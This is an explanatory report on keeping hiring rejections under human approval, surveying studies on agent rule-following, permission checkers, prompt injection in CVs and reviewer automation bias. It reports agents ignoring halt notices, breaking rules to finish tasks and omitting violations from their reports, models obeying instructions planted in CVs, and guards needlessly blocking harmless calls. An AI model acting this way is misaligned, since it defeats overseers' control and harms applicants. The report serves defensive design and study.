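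Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain because the estimated effect, after statistical adjustment, ranged from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, participants approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. They were unpaid and recruited through social media, and their task had a right answer, since each request either broke the stated limit or did not. A manager deciding on candidate 212 has no such limit to check against. The study is therefore decent evidence for showing reviewers more than the action, but weak evidence about how well they would then judge people.

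Hossain and colleagues' best screen quoted the user's original limit word for word, showed the exact action, stated the combined consequence in a sentence, and linked that sentence to the events behind it. An employer could apply the same four principles to a hiring screen, which could quote the requirements from the advertisement, show the change from "received" to "rejected", state that the candidate would lose the chance of an interview, and link each of the agent's notes to a passage in the CV.

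The consequence statement in the study described the effect without calling it a violation, and left that judgement to the reviewer. A hiring screen can similarly offer the manager "invite", "reject" and "ask for more information" as equal choices, instead of asking them to approve a rejection. It can then store the manager's choice as the approval for that action. Some agent software already offers more than yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) mentions a tool that lets the user edit an action before approving it.

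The agent should not write the approval card, because its description may differ from what it is about to do. In the design from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a gateway stores the tool call in a standard form and generates the card from the stored version. The user then signs the call's hash with a *passkey*, a sign-in credential on their phone, and the gateway executes only the stored call. An automated proof shows that, under three stated assumptions, nobody can transfer the approval to a different action or use it twice. Using a separate phone is a sensible precaution for employers too, because it keeps the passkey off the agent's computer.

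AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends saving the full context of the decision before notifying the reviewer, and showing that context in the same signed-in application where the reviewer responds. A manager who gets an approval request by email with only a summary may well decide based on the summary.

The agent can do other work while it waits for the manager. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call at the gate, tells the agent that approval is pending, and lets it continue with other tasks. After approval, the software resumes the saved call with the same parameters. The employer's agent could prepare notes on the next hundred candidates while the manager decides, which removes one practical reason to hurry the manager.

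### Batches, standing permissions and silence

A survey of 15 agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that most ask for approval of each command or call. Others bundle related actions, ask the user to approve a whole plan, or ask once for a whole session. If a decision is reserved for humans, a person has to approve the outcome of each application. A manager who approves the plan "reject everyone without relevant experience" has only set a policy, and the agent still decides which of the 400 applicants lack that experience.

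Standing permissions have the same defect. AWS accepts narrow ones for routine operations but warns that unrestricted ones "effectively remove human oversight from an entire class of operations". Even a narrow one is too broad here, since it would let the manager approve rejecting people who have not applied yet.

Batch approvals are harder to exclude because the database cannot distinguish them from individual ones. If the manager selects 340 names and clicks once, the application can create 340 approvals, each with the right candidate, action and hash, and all of them would pass the check. The employer therefore needs the application to create an approval only after the manager has opened that candidate's file and chosen an outcome. The manager can still submit the afternoon's decisions together. This rule slows careless approval but does not prevent it, because a person can open a file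 without reading it.

AWS warns against sending every action to a person, because tired reviewers start to approve without looking. That is good advice for an agent that edits spreadsheets, but it doesn't help an employer that has reserved every rejection for humans, since each one needs a person's decision.

If the manager doesn't answer, the application has to stay where it is and the vacancy open. With a timeout that approves by default, applications would be approved automatically whenever the manager was on holiday. The safe fallback in AWS's guidance is "typically blocking the operation", and the UT Austin slides forbid treating an unavailable operator as implied permission.

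A broken component should block actions, just as silence does. Engineers call this *failing closed*. GitLab's tool rules mostly work this way. If the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. But GitLab lets a tool run without approval if nobody has configured a rule for it at any level. An employer that forbids unclassified tools would have to reverse that default.

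The requirement also applies to the record of the approval. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design document from an open-source project for managing websites, describes a fault in the project's approval software. If the software failed to save who had approved an action, it wrote a warning and carried out the action anyway. The new design stops the action if the record is missing. The pseudo-code does the same by writing the log inside the transaction.

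GitLab's older rules for human programmers, described in *Merge request approval settings*, let a project cancel all approvals when someone adds to the code under review, prevent authors from approving their own changes, and make reviewers sign in again to approve. The employer could similarly cancel an approval when new documents arrive, bar the agent from approving its own proposals, and ask the manager to confirm their identity.

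### Requirements for the rest of the system

The database check is thorough, but it covers only the status of an application. The employer has to design the rest of the system so that no other part gets the power to approve people, and none can refuse them without changing a status.

One rule can cover several tools that have the same effect. *DADL* (2026), a language for describing large collections of tools, lets an organisation label each tool and write one rule for the label, which also covers any new tool that declares it. An employer could label every tool that can end an application, but the rule wouldn't cover a mislabelled tool. The database check avoids this problem for changes of status because it doesn't depend on labels.

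General tools such as a web browser or code execution need a check on each command. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the agent's code for sensitive tool calls before running it, and pauses for approval if it finds one. DADL's software also identifies the individual calls within generated code and checks each against the caller's permissions. The database check also covers the status field here, provided the browser and the code run under the agent's own restricted account. The agent must not work in a browser where the manager is signed in, because the database could not distinguish the agent's actions from the manager's. OWASP's simpler advice is to avoid open-ended tools where a specific one would do. An agent that reads CVs and writes notes may not need a browser.

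An agent can also pass work to other agents, for example by giving each of four sub-agents 100 CVs. If the sub-agents inherit the main agent's credentials, each can do everything the main agent can, however small its task. Each should instead have its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes sending the original authorisation along with the delegated task. A monitor checks every tool call against that authorisation and allows it, asks for confirmation or denies it. In this design, a separate AI agent derives the permissions from the user's request. For a reserved decision, the employer should write the permissions itself, so that no model can interpret "get this list down to 20" as permission to reject people. The database check also works for sub-agents, provided none of them can act as an approver.

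The database can't stop an agent from rejecting a candidate in a free-text email. The agent could tell candidate 212 that the employer had decided not to proceed, while the status remained "received". The candidate would probably look elsewhere, and the database would have no record of a refusal. A policy engine doesn't help much either. Uchibeke states that the system in *Before the Tool Call* evaluates actions and not content, so it can determine whether the agent may send an email to this address but not whether the email amounts to a rejection. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further by tracking labels on the information that goes into a message, and in one example it blocks an external email because of those labels. That can keep confidential data from leaving the company, but a polite refusal doesn't have to contain any.

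The safest approach is to let the agent send only fixed messages with blanks to fill in, such as a request for a certificate by a certain date. Separate software would send the rejection letter, and only after the status had changed. A person would have to send anything the agent wrote freely, as OWASP suggests for an email assistant. AWS similarly lists external communications among the operations that need stricter approval. These limits would make the agent less useful for answering candidates' questions, which matters if it handles hundreds of them. The employer could have a second model hold back messages that read like refusals, but a model can miss one.

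A model must not act as the approver. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a language model decides whether to allow or block a coding agent's command based on the agent's task, its history and the command's observed effects. This may be a reasonable way to supervise thousands of small programming steps. But if a model approves the rejection of candidate 212, the decision is automated again because no person has made it. The same is true if someone turns on the optional automatic approval in the system from *Governance by Construction*.

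The database can't detect whether a person gave an approval, because it only receives the approval from an account. The employer has to ensure that every account that can approve belongs to a named person, and that approving requires something only that person has, such as the passkey on their phone. A model can still help if it can only delay a rejection, for instance by returning a proposal because one of the agent's notes has no source in the CV.

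The most difficult cases arise when nobody changes a status or sends a message. If the agent leaves candidate 212 off the manager's list, a second check in the database can block the last invitations and keep the vacancy open until a person has decided on all 400 applications. The database can't detect that a manager rejected a candidate because of a misleading summary, since that rejection has a valid approval.

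## Experiments on whether agents keep to a prohibition

An employer that installs the database check no longer has to trust its agent with the status field, but the agent's emails and summaries still depend on whether it follows instructions. Many employers have no such check and rely only on the line in the system prompt. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often agents obey a rule they are able to break. Few tested the rule that only a person may decide, so most of the evidence comes from similar rules about approvals, permissions and stopping.

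### A lending policy in words and in code

Santander researchers de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González tested the model Llama 3.1 70B on invented banking cases, a fifth of them credit applications (*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, 2026). The model could approve a case, approve it conditionally, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and had to give reasons. One arrangement relied only on a written policy in the system prompt, while the other added checks by ordinary software. Each arrangement handled 300 cases under normal conditions and 300 under each of three kinds of stress, such as missing information.

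The most important checks were *hard gates*, fixed rules that decide a case regardless of the model's judgment. One gate escalated any transaction above $1 million with a risk score above 0.7, and another deferred any file less than 15 percent complete. The gates decided about a third of cases under normal conditions.

The study mainly examined whether deferrals gave the human reviewer anything to work with. It counted a deferral as empty if it only said something like the case "requires further review due to the complexity of the situation". When the policy was only stated in words, 27 percent of deferrals were empty, compared with 7 percent when the software also ran its checks. But the checks fill in a template that the researchers scored as perfect by definition. About 41 percent of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty, so the checks had not made the model better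 at explaining. The difference between 27 and 7 percent could also be due to chance, because the text-only arrangement produced so few deferrals.

Accuracy rose from 42 to 91 percent, partly because the formula that set the correct answers used the same risk scores, flags and completeness figures as the gates.

The paper's central finding is that governance, meaning the quality of the reasons given for deferrals, and task performance, meaning reaching the correct decision, can change independently. When the researchers removed information from the files, accuracy with the gates fell to 39 percent, but empty deferrals stayed rare at 9 percent. With the policy in words alone, accuracy fell to 33 percent and empty deferrals rose to 45 percent. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the scoring. The researchers had fixed the correct answers before removing the information, so software that deferred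 an incomplete file could be marked wrong for doing what a careful lender would do. Even so, a lender that tracks only accuracy would not notice whether its reviewers were getting usable files.

Three of the eight gates decline the case outright. A lender that copied them would move automated refusals from the model into other software, and a loan officer still wouldn't see those cases. Reserving refusals for people would require every gate to refer the case to a person instead. The study shows that software applies a threshold reliably, but it can't show whether a model would leave refusals to people, because the model was free to decline cases in both arrangements.

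### Asking an agent to stay out or to stop

A prohibition can also come from the system that the agent is trying to use. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a login message stating that automated access to a server was prohibited, which amounts to a human-only rule for that server. The agents had valid credentials and a harmless task, checking the free disk space, so the message was their only reason to stop.

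In 20 runs each, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Llama 3.3 70B mostly failed to engage with the message. Without the message, agents completed the job in 98 of 100 runs. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs when told in its prompt that the owner had authorised the check. An employer could produce the same effect by telling the agent in its prompt that it is authorised to process applications.

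Stopping an agent partway through a task was harder. Munirathinam had agents run a server health check and sent a halt notice after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. When the notice appeared in a command's output, neither model mentioned it. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, both acknowledged it every time but finished the job anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. The health check had only two or three commands left, while an agent partway through 380 rejections would have far more to finish.

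Munirathinam then put a small program around the agent that ended the run as soon as a halt notice appeared. It stopped all 120 runs with a notice, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. Without the program, the same models stopped in 23 percent of runs on the same task. The agent could not affect whether the program ended the run, so the 120 successes show that the program worked as designed. All of these tests were small, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be explained by sample size.

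### Rules that the agent has to find

Those agents ran mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. The best evidence on more recent models comes from *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 12 open models in 97 simulated workplace scenarios, for a total of 13,968 runs. In each scenario, the agent could complete its task only by breaking a rule. For example, a finance procedure required two signatures on a payment, and the payment tool showed that one was missing but would still accept the payment. Nobody was available to sign, so the agent had to either stop and report back or break the rule.

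The same rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task referred to. Agents broke 4.7 percent of the rules the user stated and 32.2 percent of those in documents. When the software told agents not to leave the work incomplete and sent them back to work if they stopped, these rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent.

The agents had usually seen the rule before they broke it. In 98 percent of the document cases under pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before the violation, and in 89 percent of a sample, it had also stated the rule in its reasoning. Agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal. Many used an emergency option when its conditions were not met, and their final reports often omitted the violation. An employer that states its human-only rule in the HR handbook should therefore repeat it in the agent's instructions,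 and should not rely on the agent to report its own breaches.

The models varied widely around these averages. Without the pressure to finish, six broke 50 to 66 percent of the rules in documents, while the other six broke 0.5 to 6.2 percent. The scenarios also gave the agents no legitimate way to finish and no way to ask for approval. An agent may well break the rule less often if it can send a proposed rejection to a manager instead.

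Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, added a simulated user who pressed the agent over several turns. In one scenario, the user urged an agent to close a building permit that still lacked a supervisor's confirmation, and the agent closed it. The study tested 12 agents in 1,072 scenarios, which covered many kinds of risk besides missing approvals, and language models judged 47 percent of the runs unsafe. Explicit warnings about prohibited actions reduced the share of unsafe runs for most kinds of risk, which again suggests that stating the rule directly helps.

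### Hiring evaluators and instructions planted in CVs

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) is the study closest to the hiring example. It tested whether four open-weight models that screen CVs would let someone without authority change the outcome. In one test, which used 56 artificial CVs for 14 jobs, an ordinary user asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate.

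With only the hiring rule in the prompt, the models complied with users' requests to override it 65 percent of the time. Adding either a ban on all changes or a list of who could make them reduced this to 6 percent. The rate fell to about 1 percent when the software also marked the user's text to set it apart from the instructions. The models could still recognise legitimate exceptions, and three of the four followed every request from an authorised user.

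Roy and colleagues call the list of permissions *role-based access control*. The term usually refers to software that blocks users who lack a permission, but here the software put the user's identity and permissions into the prompt and left the model to apply them. The fall from 65 to 1 percent is therefore evidence that well-written instructions help, and the audit did not test enforcement outside the model. The audit also concerned who may override the screening rule, and the models still chose between shortlisting and rejecting, which a human-only rule would forbid.

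The same audit also tested CVs with instructions planted in them. Without safeguards, three of the four models frequently followed these instructions. The paper reports that the right safeguards cut the rate from about 96 percent to under 6 percent, but they did not work for every model. A warning to treat the CV purely as evidence was enough for GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved greatly when the software also marked the CV's text, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the planted instructions despite both measures.

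Attacks by users or candidates reversed the model's decision 93 times in 2,191 comparisons, and every reversal came with a new fault in the model's stated reasons. In one case, the model now listed a missing qualification as present. A manager who read only the model's notes would have thought the candidate was qualified and had no reason to check the CV.

A few real candidates do this. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs in which around 1 percent contained hidden text aimed at the software. According to *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), over 90 percent of such insertions contain no instructions, only material such as hidden lists of skills. A warning to ignore instructions does not stop the software from counting skills a candidate has invented. The employer could instead compare the text the software extracts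 with the text visible on the page.

### When a second model checks the agent

Some coding agents ask a second model, called a *permission checker*, to approve their actions instead of asking the user each time. Letting a permission checker approve rejections of job applicants would break a human-only rule, but an employer might still want one to catch an agent's mistakes. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well three permission checkers work on tasks such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files.

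| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

None of the checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. This was in large part because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule that users may delete only their own files.

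The researchers then added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge all the recorded actions again. The checkers approved only 8 to 26 percent of the out-of-scope actions, depending on the product, and blocked 2 to 3 percent of the authorised ones. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which an employer's own rules may not be.

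The agents repeated all 128 operations tasks with the same rules included in the original request, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Telling the agent the rule therefore worked better than having a second model guess it.

A stronger checker did not make up for a lack of clear rules. It didn't reduce wrong approvals for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, wrong approvals fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on the harder cases, and the product blocks an action when there is no verdict. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

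In a run with explicit rules, the Codex checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually citing their small scale or reversibility. This remaining error matters especially for hiring because changing one candidate's status is also a small, reversible database edit. A checker that weighs authority against risk could approve it for the same reason.

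Small models can also misapply a real approval. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that handle refunds above a $200 limit, which need a manager's approval. After correctly releasing an approved refund, some models released a similar one without approval and treated the manager's approval as covering both. A model might also apply the approval for candidate 87 to candidate 212, but the database check prevents this.

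### Blocking a call and suggesting the next one

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written procedures. A language model first translates a company's manual into formal rules about the order of calls and the values they may contain. While the agent works, ordinary software compares each call with those rules and with what has happened so far. If a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it, quotes the relevant passage of the manual and suggests a call that is allowed.

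The researchers measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On 51 simulated banking tasks, the version that gives advice in text raised this share from 0 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1, from 33 to 80 percent for Gemma 4, and from 82 to 90 percent for Qwen3.6. To succeed, an agent had to both obey the manual and finish the job, so not every failure was a violation.

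Blocking calls without advising the agent could keep it from finishing its task. DynaGuard, a competing system in which a language model judges each call, reduced Qwen3's average success on one set of office tasks from 62 to 34 percent. In one flight-booking run, it blocked about 50 calls, including harmless searches, because it wrongly treated them as needing the user's confirmation. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, correctly blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of those the agent then booked no flight. Without any guard, agents often invented an urgent reason to justify business class, much as an agent might invent a manager's approval.

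One of MENTOR's rules forbids booking a trip until the agent has checked the distance for that route. A human-only rule has the same form, such as one that forbids rejecting a candidate until a manager has approved that rejection. The suggested next step would be to send the manager a proposal. But the translation of the manual may contain mistakes, and a language model still interprets free-text results during the run. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, not the wording of emails.

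### What instructions and outside checks achieve

| Study | What it counted | Instructions alone | With an outside check | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González | Deferrals without a useful reason | 27% | 7% | Not measured separately |
| Munirathinam | Runs that stopped after a halt notice | 23% | 100% | No false stops in 60 runs |
| Roy and colleagues | Unauthorised overrides followed | 65% with the hiring rule only, about 1% with permissions and marking | Not tested | Three of four models followed all authorised requests |
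| Yang and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions approved by the checker | Not comparable | 54–93%, or 8–26% with explicit rules | 10–37% of authorised actions blocked, or 2–3% with explicit rules |
| Anand and colleagues | Banking tasks correct in all five attempts | 0–82% | 76–90% | Other guards sometimes prevented agents from finishing |

Clear instructions can reduce violations to a few percent, but the result depends heavily on the model and the setting. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the unauthorised requests in the hiring audit once the prompt contained permissions and marking. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the same model broke 15.5 percent of the rules stated by the user and 89.7 percent of those in documents when it was under pressure to finish. An employer therefore can't infer much from a model's good score elsewhere, and has to test its own prompt, tools and documents.

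An outside check is most reliable when ordinary software can apply the rule without interpretation, as with a halt notice or a missing approval record. If the rule is right, such a check blocks little legitimate work. A model-based checker can consider more circumstances, but it allows some actions it should block and blocks some it should allow. In hiring, a candidate may lose an interview because the checker wrongly blocked an invitation or document request.

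Nearly all of these tasks were simulated. Several of the models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are no longer current, and none of the studies ran the leading companies' strongest models as agents. More recent benchmarks have useful designs for a direct test. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios with the same request, which is authorised in only one of them. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) plants false approvals in company records, such as a customer's comment that the company has already agreed to a credit.

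An experiment on hiring could give an agent 400 applications, a working rejection tool, and a rule that only the manager may use it. The manager's approvals would be genuine in half the runs and missing or forged in the rest. Researchers would need to count formal rejections as well as archived applications, missed deadlines and refusals sent by email.

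## Experiments on whether human reviewers decide for themselves

The database check can prove that a manager approved the rejection of candidate 212, but the manager may have agreed with whatever the agent proposed. Researchers have studied this in recruiters, bankers, programmers and paid volunteers. The machine influenced most of these reviewers, though some also ignored its good advice.

### Automation bias and anchoring

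The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias, which means following a machine's output without checking it enough. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. For example, a manager might miss a forged certificate because the agent didn't flag it, or reject a candidate because the agent said a certificate was missing when it was in the file.

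*Anchoring* is a related effect in which people who see a number before making their own estimate stay close to it. A manager who would have given candidate 212 seven out of ten might give five after seeing the agent's four. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes people adopting a model's pattern of decisions in this way. An anchored manager may still have read every page of the CV, so time spent on a file doesn't prove that the manager decided independently.

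The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A hiring screen therefore encourages reviewers to agree with the AI if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires filling in a form.

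### What the earlier experiments found

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had laypeople on an online job marketplace make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial, with the help of a risk score. Nearly every way of presenting the score made the predictions more accurate, but the participants did not know when to overrule it, as a reviewer should. Under all conditions, they misjudged how accurate they and the algorithm were, did not rely on it less when it performed worse, and responded to it in racially biased ways. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of such experiments, cites this study and Green's later critique of laws that depend on human review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

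In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software job. They were randomly given a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which. Dell'Acqua asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, and built the applications from an international survey that had tested it, so the recruiters' judgments could be checked against the test results. Recruiters with the good AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the recommendation automatically. Most of the effect came from experienced recruiters.

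Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a better AI can lead to worse decisions even when people act sensibly. Suppose a recruiter would accept up to about a 10 percent chance of being wrong to avoid reading a CV. If the AI's advice has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the recruiter reads the CV and, in the model, always finds the right answer. If a better AI has only a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the recruiter accepts its advice without reading the CV and is wrong 5 percent of the time. In practice, reading a CV does not guarantee the right answer, but recruiters still have an incentive to skip it, and that incentive grows as the AI improves.

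*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better where people outperformed the AI and worse where the AI outperformed people. An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer will catch an agent's mistakes without adding others. Because the comparison is with whichever was better, the result does not mean that AI made people worse than they would have been unaided.

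### Screening CVs with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested a situation close to that of the manager with 400 applications. Their 528 American participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased.

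Participants had to choose three people, so any choice among the qualified candidates favoured one group. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

| AI's recommendations | Share of them favouring white candidates | Probability that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
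| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. The lead author, Kyra Wilson, said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But even the most blatant bias reduced agreement only to about 90 percent. Some participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them.

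The experiment made it easy to follow the AI. When four candidates are about equally good and one must be rejected, a recommendation is a reasonable tie-breaker. Each participant also saw each kind of bias only once, which made it hard to notice. A manager who considers files one at a time has the same difficulty, because a bias of 74 percent shows up only in the totals. The participants were not recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference in an exploratory analysis. They were paid the same whatever they chose. They picked the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, even though the AI never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials, but they suggest that some people were barely reading.

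### HR and banking professionals

In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy followed the AI much less (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were 528 real people who had added up numbers for five minutes and had decided how much borrowed money to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing their age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more.

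One group decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally reluctant to follow the generic AI and the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is good.

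Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men instead. The generic AI's bias influenced their choices even though they frequently overruled it. An employer therefore can't treat frequent overrides as proof of independent judgment.

Explicit warnings about discrimination did not make participants more cautious. The generic AI was somewhat more accurate, which gave them a financial reason to follow its advice, so the experiment was not an entirely fair test of the warning. Still, the result casts some doubt on rules that rely on making reviewers aware of a problem. The EU AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of trying to remove it from human oversight.

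Both hiring experiments found, as Green and Chen did, that people adjust poorly to the quality of the advice they receive, but the two experiments had different results on how closely people follow it. The participants, payment and task also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals described themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They wanted to know when they should override the AI and whether their past decisions had been right. Employers may need to tell managers who have formal authority to reject the agent's proposals that using that authority is part of the job.

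### People approving an agent's actions

In CV experiments, the AI advises and the person acts, whereas with an agent the person only has to let the action happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the usual consequence as *approval fatigue*, in which people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are careless.

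In a controlled study, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and professionals working on their own systems might well do better, but they would have to refuse far more of these commands for their approval to be a strong safeguard.

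People outside the software industry missed fewer problems. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of these excessive actions. A second group, for whom a model first handled the routine actions, approved 46 percent. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about.

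Some of those approvals were probably sensible, since nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, so part of the difference may come from who was in that group. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, though they blocked different amounts.

Human review fails in similar ways in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other ways. In hiring, an agent could keep proposing to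 reject the same applicant, with a new reason each time, until a tired manager agrees. The software should therefore treat a manager's refusal as final unless the applicant's file changes.

### How to read an agreement rate

Suppose the manager reviews 400 proposals from the agent and agrees with 380 of them. That is 95 percent, which looks like rubber-stamping. But if the agent was right 380 times, a perfect reviewer would also have agreed with 95 percent. Two very different managers can produce the same figure:

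| | Attentive manager | Inattentive manager |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's 20 wrong proposals | Overturns 18 | Overturns 1 |
| Agent's 380 right proposals | Overturns 2 | Overturns 19 |
| Overall agreement | 95% | 95% |

The inattentive manager overturns one proposal in 20 regardless of its merits. The employer can distinguish this manager from the attentive one only by counting overrides of right and wrong proposals separately. An override quota would not help, because both managers already meet the same quota. Colorado's rules accept disagreement with the software as evidence of independent review, but disagreement alone is weak evidence.

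The employer also needs to know how often the manager would have agreed with the agent without seeing its proposal. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measured this by having one group decide alone and calculating how often their answers matched the AI's, separately for the AI's correct and incorrect answers. An employer could hide the agent's proposal on 100 of the 400 files, chosen at random. If the manager's decisions match the proposal on 85 of those 100 files and on 285 of the other 300, agreement is 85 percent when the proposal is hidden and 95 percent when it is visible. The estimated effect of seeing the proposal is then 10 points, but with so few files the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

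A more direct method is to record the manager's view before and after seeing the agent's. In the loan experiment of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first judged each application without the AI and then received its help. The employer can count how often the manager initially disagreed with the agent and how often the manager then switched. Switching is good when the agent found something the manager missed, so the employer again has to count right and wrong proposals separately.

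Reviewers' decisions are difficult to check against correct answers in hiring, because nobody has a list of who deserved an interview. Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre avoided this problem by using tasks with measurable results. An employer can do something similar for facts, such as whether a CV lists a certificate. For judgments about potential, it could have two other managers read a sample of applications without seeing the agent's proposals. Their shared opinion could be wrong, but it would not depend on the agent.

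### Which remedies work

Both hiring experiments directly support hiding the recommendation, since they included decisions made without one. Wilson and colleagues' participants showed no significant racial preference when they saw no recommendation. The professionals in Germany and Italy were biased even when they decided alone, so hiding the score makes a decision independent of the AI but doesn't make it fair. Hiding the score also deprives reviewers of advice that may be good.

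If the manager judges first and sees the score afterwards, the score can still inform the final decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this order, along with showing a range instead of a single score, but reports no test of either. Judging first guarantees a record of the manager's independent opinion. The manager may still abandon that opinion after seeing the score, so the employer should keep both the initial and final answers.

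The same book proposes requiring written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, again without a test. The labelling experiment with 2,784 people indirectly supports requiring both, because asking for reasons only when the manager disagrees would make disagreeing harder than agreeing. A manager could still copy the agent's reason, so the employer could also ask for one relevant fact from the CV that is missing from the agent's notes, which at least requires opening the CV.

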